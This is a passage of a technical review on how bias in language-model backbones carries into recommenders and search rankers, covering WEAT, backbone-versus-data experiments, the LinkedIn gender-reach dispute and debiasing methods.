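The same models also chose among product names from Walmart. Requests in mixed Hindi and English led the larger Llama model to choose more sports, exercise, clothing and home products, and fewer beauty and personal care products. No common stereotype obviously explains that pattern. Venkateswaran and colleagues had ChatGPT translate the requests into mixed Hindi and English, then checked the translations by hand. In their illustration of the method, "Where's a good place to eat?" becomes a request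 for "tasty food" from someone "dying of hunger". If the actual requests changed in similar ways, some of the effect may come from tone or added words.

### What happens after task training

FaiRLLM, CFaiRLLM and the studies of new users and dialect all tested prompted models. A prompted model is the backbone itself, including any instruction tuning, so these results show which associations a recommender could inherit. They are weak evidence about a system like PLUM or GenRec, which is trained extensively on viewing data. The tests are closer to how LinkedIn's product teams can use 360Brew, by giving it new tasks as prompts, though it was first trained on LinkedIn's data.

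Goksu, Yilmaz and Gunduz Oguducu (2026), in *Preprocessing Choices in Fine-Tuning Data Matter*, studied fine-tuned recommenders, on which there is less evidence. They trained several versions of a language model to recommend films from MovieLens, then added descriptions of age or gender to the prompt while keeping the viewing history fixed. The software blocked any token that did not continue a real title in the catalogue, so every list contained ten valid entries. This prevents the output errors that can be mistaken for bias, as happened with the small Gemma and Llama models.

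The versions differed only in their training data. Balancing the age groups narrowed some of the gaps between them with little loss of accuracy. Balancing men and women lowered accuracy and did not improve any of the gender measures. Adding examples with facts about the films reduced the range of similarity (SNSR) for gender and narrowed the differences in accuracy between groups for both age and gender. It had mixed effects on the other measures.

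Gender balancing failed here much as it did in the experiments with RoBERTa, where equal numbers of men's and women's biographies left the bias almost unchanged. Equalising the numbers of male and female viewers does not change what each group watched. The results also show that the adaptation data influence how a recommender responds to demographic descriptions. However, Goksu and colleagues did not vary the backbone, so their experiment cannot show how much of that response the recommender inherited from it. Repeating the test on the same recommender trained from two different backbones would help to measure the inherited part.

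### Combinations that remain unstudied

*Rethinking Fairness in LLM-Based Recommender Systems* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts the research by the source of the bias and by who or what it affects. Its table lists 13 studies of how social attributes such as gender and race affect users, but the entry for how they affect items is "Rarely studied explicitly". Research on items could test whether a recommender shows fewer books by women or fewer songs by African musicians.

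They attribute the gap mainly to a lack of data. Catalogues seldom record the gender or ethnicity of the people behind an item, and what counts as a benefit to them depends on the field. A musician may earn something from every play, while an employer gains nothing from a job advert that attracts only unsuitable applicants.

The table has only one study of how a model's cultural knowledge affects users and providers together. Such a study has to measure the effects on both groups at the same time and separate associations learned in pre-training from ordinary popularity. This is difficult because the two usually push recommendations in the same direction. If a bookshop's recommender rarely suggests Nigerian novels, the cause may be that few customers bought them or that the backbone's training data contained little text about them. Removing a genre from the training data, as Jiang and colleagues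 did, is one way to start separating these causes.

Ma and colleagues also point out that most of the evidence is in English and that many studies report a single run, although a generative recommender can give different answers to the same request. Researchers usually examine one list at a time. A real user's clicks enter the history that the next list depends on, so a small skew in the first recommendations could fade or grow. Few of the studies follow users long enough to show which happens.

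## Measuring inherited bias and tracing it to its source

Choosing the backbone with the lowest bias score gives a company the least biased search engine only if backbone scores predict bias in the finished system. Even then, an engineer who finds a biased ranking still has to work out whether the backbone caused it, and people outside the company usually cannot determine this.

### The embedding association test

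Much of the argument about prediction concerns the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced it in 2017 to check whether word vectors reproduce associations that psychologists had found in people. It takes two sets of target words, such as male-dominated occupations *X* and female-dominated occupations *Y*, and two sets of attribute words, such as *A* = {he, him} and *B* = {she, her}. The association of a single word *w* is

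$$s(w,A,B) = \text{mean}_{a \in A}\cos(w,a) - \text{mean}_{b \in B}\cos(w,b)$$

and the effect size compares the two sets of targets:

$$d = \frac{\text{mean}_{x \in X}\,s(x,A,B) - \text{mean}_{y \in Y}\,s(y,A,B)}{\text{std}_{w \in X \cup Y}\,s(w,A,B)}$$

Suppose that "engineer" and "mechanic" have associations of 0.10 and 0.06, while "nurse" and "receptionist" have −0.08 and −0.04. The two averages are 0.14 apart and the standard deviation of all four values is 0.073, so the effect size is 1.9. The maximum for sets of equal size is 2.

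Because of the division, the effect size measures how cleanly the two sets separate, not how far apart they are. If training shrank all four associations to a tenth of their size, *d* would still be 1.9, although a ranker using these embeddings would favour one gender by much less. That alone is a reason to doubt that WEAT can predict how biased a product will be.

### Testing whether WEAT predicts bias

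In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) compared WEAT scores with bias in applications across hundreds of trained models. They used word2vec and fastText, two older methods that give each word one fixed vector, and trained systems for two tasks on top of the frozen vectors. The tasks were coreference (working out who a pronoun refers to), which they tested on WinoBias, and detecting hate speech in English and Spanish tweets.

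To vary the level of bias, they removed stereotyped or counter-stereotyped sentences from the text used to train the vectors. They also moved the vectors for pairs such as "she" and "housekeeper" closer together or further apart after training. They measured application bias as the difference between groups in precision (the share of a system's positive answers that are right) or recall (the share of the true cases it finds).

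No correlation held across all tasks, languages and methods. The clearest was a moderate positive correlation for coreference with word2vec, but it was absent with fastText. In English hate speech detection, the correlation with the recall gap was positive when the researchers had moved the vectors and negative when they had edited the training text, so the combined data showed no correlation. The researchers advise engineers to test the application directly.

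The Spanish experiments also showed how easily a word list can skew a bias measurement. In the existing Spanish translation of WEAT, the nouns for both science and art were almost all grammatically feminine, and words that share a grammatical gender tend to have closer vectors regardless of meaning. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had to rebalance the lists, often with adjectives that have both masculine and feminine forms.

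### Why the correlation comes and goes

Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, suspected that the intrinsic and extrinsic metrics had been measuring different biases. WEAT's standard gender word lists cover careers and family, or maths, science and the arts, while WinoBias covers occupations such as physician and secretary. They repeated the English experiments with 45 sets of word vectors and drew WEAT's words from the test data for each application.

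The rank correlation between WEAT and coreference bias was 0.83 to 0.91 when WEAT used words from WinoBias, and −0.22 to 0.11 when it used the standard lists. The choice of words for WEAT may not explain the whole difference, because the researchers also used the same lists to alter the vectors. In the runs with standard lists, they altered associations with careers and school subjects, which may have barely changed the occupations that WinoBias tests.

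Still, deliberately changing the vectors also changed the application's bias, which is good evidence that the vectors affected it. But vectors with a WEAT score of 0 still produced a coreference gap of about 0.1 in F1, a score that combines precision and recall. Some of that gap may come from the coreference system's own training data.

For hate speech, matching the words hardly helped, and the correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.33 across gender and race. Katô and Miyao suggest that a tweet can contain a hateful word without being hate speech, so a measure built on single words misses what the detector responds to. If they are right, WEAT should do worst on tasks that depend on whole passages, such as search.

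The choice of text matters for newer kinds of model too. Orgad and Belinkov (2022), in *Choose Your Lenses*, studied RoBERTa classifiers trained to predict occupations from biographies, including versions trained on balanced data or with gendered words removed. Their intrinsic measure was how easily a second classifier could extract gender from the model's internal vectors. This measure explained more than half of the variation in one kind of application bias when the vectors came from the biographies (*r*² = 0.567), but almost none when they came from WinoBias sentences (*r*² = 0.025). They took all these measurements on the fine-tuned models, so even the higher figure does not show that testing the backbone before fine-tuning would have predicted the bias.

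Orgad and Belinkov also found that the make-up of the test set can reverse the result of an extrinsic measure. On the original test set of biographies, occupations with more women in the training data tended to have a precision gap in women's favour, with a correlation of 0.71. When the researchers discarded test examples so that every occupation had equal numbers of women and men, the correlation for the same classifier became −0.89.

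An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a classifier recognises 80% of female nurses and 60% of male nurses, and wrongly labels 2% of other women and 0.5% of other men as nurses. The table gives its precision for the label "nurse" on two test sets, each including 10,000 women and 10,000 men who are not nurses.

| Nurses in the test set | Precision for women | Precision for men |
|---|---|---|
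| 900 women, 100 men | 720 of 920, or 78% | 60 of 110, or 55% |
| 100 women, 100 men | 80 of 280, or 29% | 60 of 110, or 55% |

Discarding 800 female nurses from the test set turns women's advantage in precision into a disadvantage, because false positives now outnumber true positives. An auditor who reports only precision on one test set could therefore find either result, depending on the test set. Orgad and Belinkov recommend using balanced test sets and several measures.

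Sentence templates cause similar problems. To test BERT-type models, which need a context for each word, researchers place words in supposedly neutral sentences. Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (*Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, 2021) drew 20 random sets of ten occupations for each gender and scored them for bias with different templates. Neutral templates should have ranked the sets in much the same order, but many correlations were weak and some were negative, including a slightly negative one between "There is the ___" and "The ___ is there". Results were more stable when the researchers used the occupation's own vector instead of one for the whole sentence.

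Delobelle and colleagues then fine-tuned five BERT-type models on the biographies and found that some intrinsic measures, including a variant of WEAT, correlated with bias in the finished classifiers. With only five models, a correlation has to reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant, so a few strong correlations among the many measures tested are weak evidence.

All of these results come from older models that use fixed word vectors or encoders of about BERT's size, and Katô and Miyao warn that their results do not carry over directly to large language models. In a dense retriever, intrinsic and extrinsic measures should agree more closely, because the retriever ranks passages by comparing embeddings. An engineer can therefore test the adapted retriever with real queries and passages. A WEAT score for single words in the backbone would have all the weaknesses described here.

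### Separating the backbone from the training data

The definition of inherited bias suggests the main control, which is to train models with different backbones in the same way on the same data and compare them. The experiments on reward models trained on identical preference data did this. In a smaller example from the hate speech study, detectors built on unaltered fastText vectors had a precision 10 points higher for abuse aimed at men than for abuse aimed at women. With unaltered word2vec vectors, precision was 4 points lower for abuse aimed at men. Changing the vectors therefore reversed the gap in precision, but the gap in recall stayed the same.

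Two public backbones usually differ in size, pre-training text and many other ways, so swapping one for the other can show that the backbone affects bias, but not which difference is responsible. A swap also does not reveal stereotypes that both backbones share. Starting from random weights can reveal them, as it did for RoBERTa's bias about surgeons. But a network without pre-training usually does the task worse, and its extra errors may fall unevenly on different groups, so researchers need to report its accuracy alongside its bias.

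Engineers can also save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, at each stage and run the same test on every copy. Such comparisons linked retrievers' preference for AI-written text to training on relevance labels. For Netflix's GenRec, the natural checkpoints would be the off-the-shelf LLM, the model after Phase 1 and the model after Phase 2. As with RoBERTa, a bias that is the same size at the start and the end may not have persisted in between.

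These comparisons work only if the queries, the prompt and the document collection stay the same. If a company changed its backbone in the same week as it imported a new batch of job adverts, the adverts could have caused any change in the rankings. Changes to the prompt are easy to overlook, because engineers often reword prompts to suit a new model.

### A two-by-two example

Changing the backbone and the training data together, in every combination, gives an estimate of each one's effect. Suppose that a recruitment site measures the share of suitable men who appear on the first page of results minus the share of suitable women. It trains two backbones on two sets of data, perhaps recruiters' clicks (data 1) and expert judgements (data 2), and gets these gaps:

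| | Data 1 | Data 2 | Difference between datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone A | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Backbone B | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Difference between backbones | 0.08 | 0.08 | |

Changing the backbone from A to B reduces the gap by 0.08 whichever data the site uses, and changing the data reduces it by 0.10 with either backbone. Making both changes reduces the gap from 0.30 to 0.12. If the two changes cost the same, the site should change the data first.

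The effects do not always add up so neatly. Suppose instead that backbone B with data 2 also gives 0.20. The backbone now makes a difference of 0.08 with data 1 and none with data 2. Statisticians call this an interaction, and its size is

$$I = (A_1 - B_1) - (A_2 - B_2) = 0.08 - 0 = 0.08$$

where each letter stands for a backbone and each number for a dataset. The average effect of the backbone is 0.04, which is wrong for both datasets. An interaction like this would arise if the expert judgements were thorough enough to overwrite whatever the backbones had learned, while the clicks left some of it in place. The image experiments in which more fine-tuning data removed the gendered backbone's effect followed this pattern.

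The interaction was different in the toxicity experiment with RoBERTa, where either the pre-trained weights or the task data alone could produce much of the bias. A company that tests only three of the four cells to save money can miss an interaction like this.

The 0.08 in the first table is also a difference between two backbones, so it doesn't measure all the bias that backbone A contributes. The best combination still has a gap of 0.12, which could come from a stereotype that both backbones share, a skew in both datasets, or the collection of profiles. A third row for a model that starts from random weights would help to separate these causes.

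Training results also vary by chance, because the order of the examples and the starting values of any new layer are random. Suppose the results of repeated runs of the same combination have a standard deviation of 0.03. With one run per cell, the standard error is 0.03 for the average effect of the backbone and 0.06 for the interaction, so an interaction of 0.08 would be hard to tell from noise. Five runs per cell, each with its own random seed, reduce the errors to about 0.013 and 0.027. Katô and Miyao trained their systems ten times on the unaltered vectors for this reason. With a model of LinkedIn's or Netflix's size, 20 runs would be expensive, which may be why such experiments mostly use small models.

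### Comparing models by their answers

People outside a company can't retrain its system and often can't find out which backbone it uses. In *Bias Similarity Measurement*, Jeong, Ma and Houmansadr (2026) propose comparing models by how they answer the same questions about social groups. They suggest that an unusually close match could reveal "cloning or hidden inheritance". They tested 30 language models from the Llama, Gemma, GPT and Gemini families with more than a million prompts.

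One of their question sets, BBQ, gives a short scene and three possible answers. A scene might mention an older and a younger customer at a bank, then ask which of them forgot a password. If the scene does not say, the right answer is "unknown". For the answers in which a model names somebody, the lean is

$$s = 2\,\frac{n_{\text{stereotyped}}}{n_{\text{named}}} - 1$$

which runs from −1 to 1. For scenes that leave the answer open, the method multiplies the lean by the share of questions on which the model failed to answer "unknown". Jeong and colleagues combine this score with several others, including how often two models choose each answer and, where they can get them, how similar the models' internal vectors are.

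A model's internal vectors retain traces of the backbone it was built from. In the five pairs with reported averages, the average similarity between a backbone's vectors and those of its instruction-tuned version was at least 0.94, where 1 means the two sets match. But this comparison requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders do not have for closed systems.

Answers are a much poorer guide to how models are related. Instruction tuning cut the average bias score of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 from 18.6 to 1.4 (on a scale from −100 to 100), so the base and tuned versions look quite different. Vicuna and Alpaca are both chat models that outside teams fine-tuned from Llama, yet on gender Vicuna scored −15.1 and Alpaca +18.1.

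It could also link models that are unrelated. Jeong and colleagues describe the bias profiles of Google's Gemma 3 Instruct and OpenAI's GPT-4 as nearly identical, although the two come from different companies (the OpenAI models of that generation in their list are in fact GPT-4o mini). The scoring makes such coincidences likely, because any two models that have learned to answer "unknown" to open questions will get similar scores, whatever they would otherwise have answered. Suppose that a model answers 100 open questions with 60 unknowns, 30 stereotyped answers and 10 contrary ones. Its lean is 0.5 and its score is 0.2. After tuning, it gives 96 unknowns, 3 stereotyped answers and 1 contrary one. Its lean is still 0.5, but its score falls to 0.02.

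Differences reappear in UnQover, another question set, which offers no "unknown" option. GPT-4o mini often declined to choose in BBQ but favoured women in UnQover. Jeong and colleagues treat comparisons between companies as descriptive, not causal. A close match could justify asking a vendor which backbone it used, though shared training data or similar safety training could also explain it.

The method would need adapting for search, since rerankers and dense retrievers do not answer questions. An auditor could instead compare how two systems rank the same documents, but two companies rarely search the same collection.

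### The dispute over women's reach on LinkedIn

In late 2025, women on LinkedIn began presenting themselves as men to test whether their posts would reach more people. Lucy Ferguson changed her name on the site for 24 hours and reported 818% more impressions than in the previous seven days, according to *Does white men's content get seen by more people on LinkedIn?* (Hinchliffe, 2025). Rosie Taylor changed only her gender setting, and her reach rose by 220%. Cass Cooper's visibility fell, which she attributed to the site now registering her as a Black man.

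The Independent traces the trend to an earlier test by the entrepreneurs Cindy Gallop and Jane Evans, who had more than 154,000 followers between them. They asked two men with around 9,400 followers to post the same content at the same time. The men got much higher engagement and reach.

LinkedIn's head of responsible AI, Sakshi Jain, replied that its systems do not use age, race or gender to select what people see in the feed, but use signals such as position, industry, network and activity. She added that LinkedIn's teams had tested a number of the disputed posts and found that gender and pronouns had not influenced their distribution, according to Social Media Today's *Does LinkedIn’s algorithm promote male profiles over female?*. LinkedIn also runs internal tests of whether it ranks one group systematically lower than another, but outsiders cannot rerun them.

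The users' results are dramatic, but reach on social media varies a great deal. Suppose that a member's reach varies across periods with a standard deviation of one doubling. Between any two periods, a rise of 220% or more would then happen by chance about one time in eight, and a rise of 818% or more about one time in 84. If a thousand people tried the experiment, around a dozen would see a rise like Ferguson's by chance, and they would be the most likely to post about it. An AFP reporter's similar test, in a story carried by SpaceDaily, also compared one week with the week before. Gallop and Evans avoided comparing different periods by having everyone post at once, but the four participants had different networks and posting histories.

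If changing only the gender setting really raised a member's reach, that would contradict LinkedIn's reply, because the member's job, network and writing stayed the same. If changing a name or photo really raised it, that would not contradict the reply, since readers may respond differently to a man. Some women went further and had AI rewrite their profiles as if a man had written them, which changes the text that the system reads.

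A feed can disadvantage women without using gender as a signal. Hinchliffe points out that if men have better positions and networks in business, a system that relies on those signals will favour men. In The Washington Post's *Why women on LinkedIn are masquerading as men*, one expert suggests that users' bias might be shaping the algorithm, in which case the feed's bias would be induced. Carol Kulik of the University of South Australia expects the system to respond to gendered language. It could do so through a language-model backbone's existing associations with names and writing styles.

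By November 2025, LinkedIn had already published its work on a Llama-based retriever for the feed, but a user could not tell which models had ranked a particular post. In March 2026, LinkedIn described rebuilding the feed's recommendation system with large language models, as PPC Land's *LinkedIn rebuilds its feed from scratch with LLMs and GPU powered ranking* (2026) reports.

Outsiders could run a much better test by having a few hundred volunteers choose their gender setting each week by coin toss, post as usual and report every result, including those that show no difference. This could establish whether the setting affects reach. It would not show whether an effect came from the backbone, the click data or a hand-written rule, because only LinkedIn can change one of those without changing the others.

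### Missing group labels and small samples

Both companies and outside auditors often lack the labels they need to compare groups. Behzad and colleagues, who audited LinkedIn's candidate search tool, note that only about 6% of its US members have told the company their race or ethnicity. For the rest, LinkedIn estimates probabilities from surnames, locations and survey answers, then discards these probabilities after aggregating them. The auditors inferred gender from first names using US government records and two commercial services, which left 2.3% of some 26,000 candidates without a label. For the 5,700 profiles they also checked by hand, the inferred gender matched the manual label 95% of the time.

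Random errors in gender labels make the gap between men and women look smaller than it is, especially when women are a small minority. If 30% of men and 20% of women reach the first page, and 5% of each group is mislabelled, the measured gap is 9 points instead of 10 when there are equal numbers of men and women. In a pool of 900 men and 100 women, 45 of the 140 people labelled as women are men, and the measured gap falls to 6.7 points. Audits of male-dominated occupations, where bias against women may matter most, will therefore tend to understate that bias.

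Limited access also restricts the samples researchers can collect. Behzad and colleagues used a cheaper version of the recruiting tool, which showed only people within three degrees of connection to the account holder and at most 2,000 candidates a day. Many searches also included members whose details the tool hid, and the researchers found only eight job-specific queries for which these members made up less than 1% of the results.

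An auditor needs roughly 1,570 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gap in how often two equal-sized groups reach the first page, if about half of each group does. Detecting a 2-point gap takes about 9,800 per group. If one group makes up only 3% of the candidates, as women of a particular ethnicity might, detecting the 5-point gap takes about 27,000 candidates in all, slightly more than Behzad and colleagues collected. These figures are optimistic because they treat every candidate as an independent observation, although candidates in the same search compete for the same places.

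## Correcting bias in the backbone, in task training and in the output

A company that finds a biased ranking can correct the backbone before task training, change the task training, or adjust the finished system. Correcting the backbone may be the most efficient option, because one correction could serve every product that uses it. However, the model often relearns the same bias from the task data during task training.

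### Debiasing a backbone before fine-tuning

Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested how well bias correction in RoBERTa lasts through further fine-tuning. They fine-tuned the model on one task with a penalty for bias, discarded the output layer, and fine-tuned the rest of the model on a second task with no further correction.

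For hate speech, the penalty discouraged the model from relying on the names of groups. Let φ(*w*, *x*) be the change in the model's prediction for a text *x* when the researchers delete the word *w*. The loss is

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha \sum_{w \in x \cap W} \varphi(w,x)^2$$

where *W* is a list of words such as "Muslim" and α sets the strength of the penalty. For gender they used adversarial training, which trains the model against a classifier that tries to detect the attribute. They tried both methods for dialect.

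The table compares four ways of training. For the two hate speech datasets, from the sites Gab and Stormfront, it shows the gap in false alarms between group names. For toxicity, it shows the percentage of tweets in African American English that the model correctly labeled harmless. For coreference, it shows the gap in F1 between stereotyped and counter-stereotyped sentences.

| Final task | Ordinary fine-tuning | Earlier task, no correction | Earlier task, corrected | Correction in the final task |
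|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gab (lower is better) | 20.0 | 14.0 | 12.2 | 4.2 |
| Stormfront (lower is better) | 11.5 | 8.3 | 6.9 | 3.8 |
| Toxicity (higher is better) | 78.8 | 79.0 | 81.2 | 77.5 |
| Coreference (lower is better) | 8.0 | 10.5 | 9.3 | not tested |

Correcting bias while training the model on an earlier task reduced bias in hate speech and toxicity detection, but left coreference resolution more biased than ordinary fine-tuning did. Most of the improvement in hate speech detection came from training on a second hate speech dataset, with or without the correction. The correction contributed only 1.8 points on Gab, less than the variation between runs. It contributed more when both stages used halves of the same dataset, and the gap fell from 17.7 to 10.0.

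For hate speech, correcting the final task directly worked far better than the earlier correction, but it reduced the F1 score on Gab from 49.6 to 43.4. The earlier correction did not lower the score.

These results are compatible with those of Steed and colleagues, who found that debiasing RoBERTa with SentDebias did almost nothing to reduce bias in the fine-tuned classifier. SentDebias changes embeddings without training the model how to treat group names in any particular task. Jin and colleagues trained a model to give those names little weight in a task much like the final one, and its sensitivity to them stayed low throughout later fine-tuning. In the occupation task, Steed and colleagues found that the classifier learned the bias from the biographies, so no repair to the backbone could prevent it.

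Freezing the corrected weights was an unreliable way to preserve the correction. On Stormfront, it widened the gap from 6.9 to 8.2 and lowered the F1 score from 56 to 47. Jin and colleagues suggest that a frozen model has less capacity to learn the new task, so it relies on crude cues.

### Removing a direction from the embeddings

Projection, the operation that SentDebias uses, corrects bias with less computation. In its simplest form, it subtracts the part of each word's embedding that lies along a single direction *g*, which points from "she" towards "he", so that the embedding no longer leans towards either word.

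Gonen and Goldberg (2019) argue in *Lipstick on a Pig* that projecting out the gender direction mostly hides the bias. For example, in three-number embeddings where the second number encodes gender, "nurse" might be (0.6, −0.4, 0.5), "receptionist" (0.6, −0.3, 0.4) and "mechanic" (0.6, 0.4, −0.5). Projection sets the second number to zero in all three, but the cosine between "nurse" and "receptionist" is still 0.99, while the cosine between "nurse" and "mechanic" is 0.18. A recruitment model can therefore still treat the two female-dominated jobs alike, and differently from the male-dominated one.

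"Lipstick on a Pig" tested whether projection removes gender bias from real word vectors, using the 500 words most associated with men and the 500 most associated with women, excluding explicitly gendered words such as "mother". After projection, an algorithm that sorted the vectors into two clusters, with no information about gender, reproduced the original division for 92.5% of the words, down from 99.9%. A classifier trained on 1,000 words predicted the original association of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy, down from 98.3%. The paper also tested a method that trains word vectors from scratch to keep gender in a single removable number. Compared with projection, clustering reproduced the division for fewer words (85.6%), but the classifier was more accurate (96.5%).

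Strongly associated words are the easiest to sort, so these figures overstate what remains for typical words. Recoverable information also isn't necessarily harmful, since nurses and receptionists have things in common besides gender. But the objection refutes the claim that an embedding with no component along *g* is free of gender bias. In the earlier example of a search for "how to become a pilot", projection would close the gap between the man's page and the woman's page only because the example represented gender with a single number.

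### Training a ranker against a gender detector

Adversarial training tries to remove any bias that a classifier can detect anywhere in the model's internal vectors. *Societal Biases in Retrieved Contents* (Rekabsaz, Kopeinik and Schedl, 2021) applied it to BERT rerankers. The encoder *f* turns a query and a passage into a vector *z*. One output layer uses *z* to compute a relevance score, and a second, the adversary, uses it to predict whether the text contains gendered words.

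The two outputs have competing losses. The relevance loss *L*ᵣ falls when relevant passages score higher than irrelevant ones, and the adversary's loss *L*ₐ falls when it detects gendered text correctly. Each output layer trains to reduce its own loss, but the encoder's weights change by

$$\Delta\theta_f = -\eta\left(\frac{\partial L_r}{\partial \theta_f} - \lambda\,\frac{\partial L_a}{\partial \theta_f}\right)$$

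The minus sign before λ reverses the adversary's gradient, so the encoder learns to produce vectors that improve relevance scoring and make the adversary less accurate. A larger λ gives more weight to the second aim.

The researchers started from rerankers they had already fine-tuned. They froze these and trained only the adversary, then trained all the parts together. About 79% of the training examples contained no gendered words, so they discarded some of these to get equal numbers of examples with and without gendered words. Otherwise the adversary detected gender poorly, and training the encoder against it was not useful.

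The researchers tested two small BERT models on 215 questions for which they judged that gender-skewed results would be socially harmful. NFaiRR, the neutrality measure described earlier, is 1 when the results are as neutral as possible given the candidates. NDCG again measures search quality.

| Ranker | Training | NFaiRR | NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers | Ordinary | 0.852 | 0.211 |
| | Mild adversarial | 0.888 | 0.212 |
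| | Fairest version | 0.915 | 0.173 |
| Four layers | Ordinary | 0.854 | 0.252 |
| | Mild adversarial | 0.900 | 0.258 |
| | Fairest version | 0.931 | 0.197 |

The fairest versions lost about a fifth of their search quality, and that loss may explain some of the gain in fairness. A random ordering of the same 200 candidates would score 0.948 on NFaiRR, higher than any of the rankers, because less relevant passages tend to mention gender less. A ranker that simply got worse would move towards that score. The mild versions are better evidence, since they gained fairness without losing quality.

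The adversary learns to predict whether a text is gendered, not which gender it mentions. The method therefore pushes passages about both women and men down the ranking, which raises the NFaiRR score. For the pilot query, both career stories could drop below a page of licensing rules while the man's story still ranks above the woman's.

### Turning down separate word senses

Afzali, Velae and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Gender Bias in Retrieval via a Backpack Architecture*, built a reranker with a setting for gender that engineers can change after training. A Backpack language model stores several fixed vectors, called senses, for each word. Its output at position *i* is a weighted sum of the senses of all the words in the text:

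$$o_i = \sum_{j}\sum_{\ell} m_\ell\,\alpha_{\ell i j}\,C(x_j)_\ell$$

Here *C*(*x*ⱼ)_ℓ is sense ℓ of word *j*, and α is a weight that depends on the context. The researchers added the multiplier *m*_ℓ, which is normally 1.

To find the senses that carry gender, they took pairs such as "he" and "she" and calculated the cosine between the two words' vectors for each sense. A strongly negative average across the pairs means that the sense's vectors for male and female words point in opposite directions. They then set *m* to 0.5 for the two most negative senses.

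On MS MARCO, this reduced the rank bias of the top ten results from 0.064 to 0.053 and NDCG from 0.402 to 0.395. The small loss of quality is expected because the multiplier applies to the same numbered sense of every word, and those senses also carry meanings unrelated to gender.

The evidence for the gain in fairness is limited. Opposite skews can cancel out in the rank bias score, and the test counted only three words for each gender. The researchers also trained a GPT-2 reranker of the same size but published only its search quality, so it is unclear how a Backpack's bias compares with that of an ordinary backbone. The method cannot correct a reranker built on Llama, because Llama has no separate senses whose weights can be reduced.

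### Learned prompts for a recommender

Adversarial training can also leave the model's weights unchanged. In *UP5*, Hua, Ge and colleagues (2023) worked with P5, a recommender with about 110 million weights that represents users and films only as numbers. When they asked P5 in words for a user's gender, it did no better than guessing. But a classifier given P5's internal vectors for the user reached an AUC of 74.7%. AUC is the chance that the classifier gives a randomly chosen woman a higher "female" score than a randomly chosen man, so guessing gives 50%.

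P5 probably learned this bias from viewing records, since pre-training text contains nothing useful about "user 10" or "movie 798". If so, the bias is induced, though the same remedy could also work for an inherited one.

The remedy is a learned prompt, a short series of trainable vectors placed before the input. Training alternates between the classifier, which learns to detect the attribute, and the prompt, which minimises

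$$L = L_{\text{rec}} - \lambda L_{\text{dis}}$$

where the two terms are the recommendation loss and the classifier's loss. A prompt of five vectors adds less than 0.1% to the size of the model. Users could choose which attributes to hide, and a small extra network combines the prompts for several attributes.

Hiding gender reduced the AUC to 54.2%. It also made P5 less accurate at picking the right film out of 101: its success rate fell from 20.6% to 16.4% without a viewing history and from 30.3% to 26.8% with one. Hiding age reduced the AUC from 67.4% to 52.9% but slightly improved the recommendations, perhaps because the prompt is also trained on the recommendation task.

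A low AUC means that the classifier can no longer identify women, but women may still get worse recommendations than men. In *Towards Fair Large Language Model-based Recommender Systems without Costly Retraining*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) checked this when they applied the learned prompts to BIGRec, the recommender that Jiang and colleagues studied. With the prompts, the gap between men and women in how often the top five contained the right film rose from 0.83 to 0.92 percentage points, and overall accuracy fell from 2.20% to 1.98%. Only about 110 of the 5,000 tests produced a correct recommendation, so the change in the gap could be chance, but there is no sign that the prompts narrowed it.

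### New codes for rarely watched items

Popularity bias needs a different remedy, because the training loss produces much of it. In *Echoes in Filter Bubble*, Yin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied generative recommenders that, like PLUM, write out a code for each item. One of them, LC-Rec, filled its lists with 24,212 items from the most popular fifth of the catalogue and only 560 from the rest.

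They trace this to two causes. Each training step moves the embedding *e* of a code token *c* by an amount proportional to

$$\big(\mathbb{1}[c = \text{target}] - P(c)\big)\,X$$

where *X* represents the user's history. The bracket is positive when *c* is the right answer and negative otherwise. Tokens from popular items' codes are often the right answer. Tokens found mainly in rare items' codes seldom are, so nearly every step pushes them slightly away from users.

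The other cause is that a code has several tokens, and the errors multiply. If the model overweights the popular item by a factor of 1.5 at each of four steps, the rare item's relative chance falls by a factor of 1.5⁴, or about 5, compared with 1.5 for a single step.

Their recommender, Ghost, therefore changes the codes. Popular items get ordinary codes. A rare item takes the whole code of the most similar popular item and adds a few tokens of its own, so the two compete only at the point where the popular item's code ends. Ghost also adds a loss that applies when the right answer is a rare item:

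$$L = L_{\text{usual}} - \alpha\sum_{c}\log\big(1-P(c)\big)$$

The sum covers tokens from the codes of similar popular items, so the model pays a penalty for considering them likely.

Across three sets of Amazon products, Ghost found the right rare item 64% more often than the best standard generative recommender, but overall it found the right item 7.5% less often than LC-Rec. On musical instruments, rare items made up 38% of Ghost's recommendations, compared with 2% of LC-Rec's. But the right rare item appeared in the top ten only 1.7% of the time, so many of the extra rare items were not what the user chose next.

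The codes account for most of the improvement. Without the extra loss, the success rate for rare instruments was 1.6%. With the extra loss but ordinary codes, it was just under 1%, the same as for a standard model with similar codes. An existing system would therefore need new codes and new training to use the method, and it could need both again whenever a rare item became popular.

The backbone still made a difference. When Yin and colleagues trained LC-Rec on Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, the items recommended by the largest model were on average a third less popular than those recommended by the smallest. The larger models may be better at learning about rare items, so this result does not show that they started with different preferences.

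### Unlearning biased examples after training

Retraining a large recommender to fix one bias takes days of computing. FUDLR, the method that Li and colleagues propose, instead estimates which training examples caused the bias and reverses their effect on the weights. Let *B* be any measure of bias that the system can differentiate. The influence of a training example *z* on it is

$$I(z) = -\nabla B^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(z)$$

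where *L*(*z*) is the loss on that example and *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss over all examples. A high value means that training on *z* increased the bias. FUDLR selects a small set *U* of examples with high influence, while trying to spare those that matter for accuracy. It then makes a single correction,

$$\Delta\theta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{z \in U} H^{-1}\nabla L(z)$$

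which moves the weights to roughly where they would be if the model had never trained on those *n*ᵤ of its *n* examples. To save time, it corrects only the last layer of the LoRA adapters.

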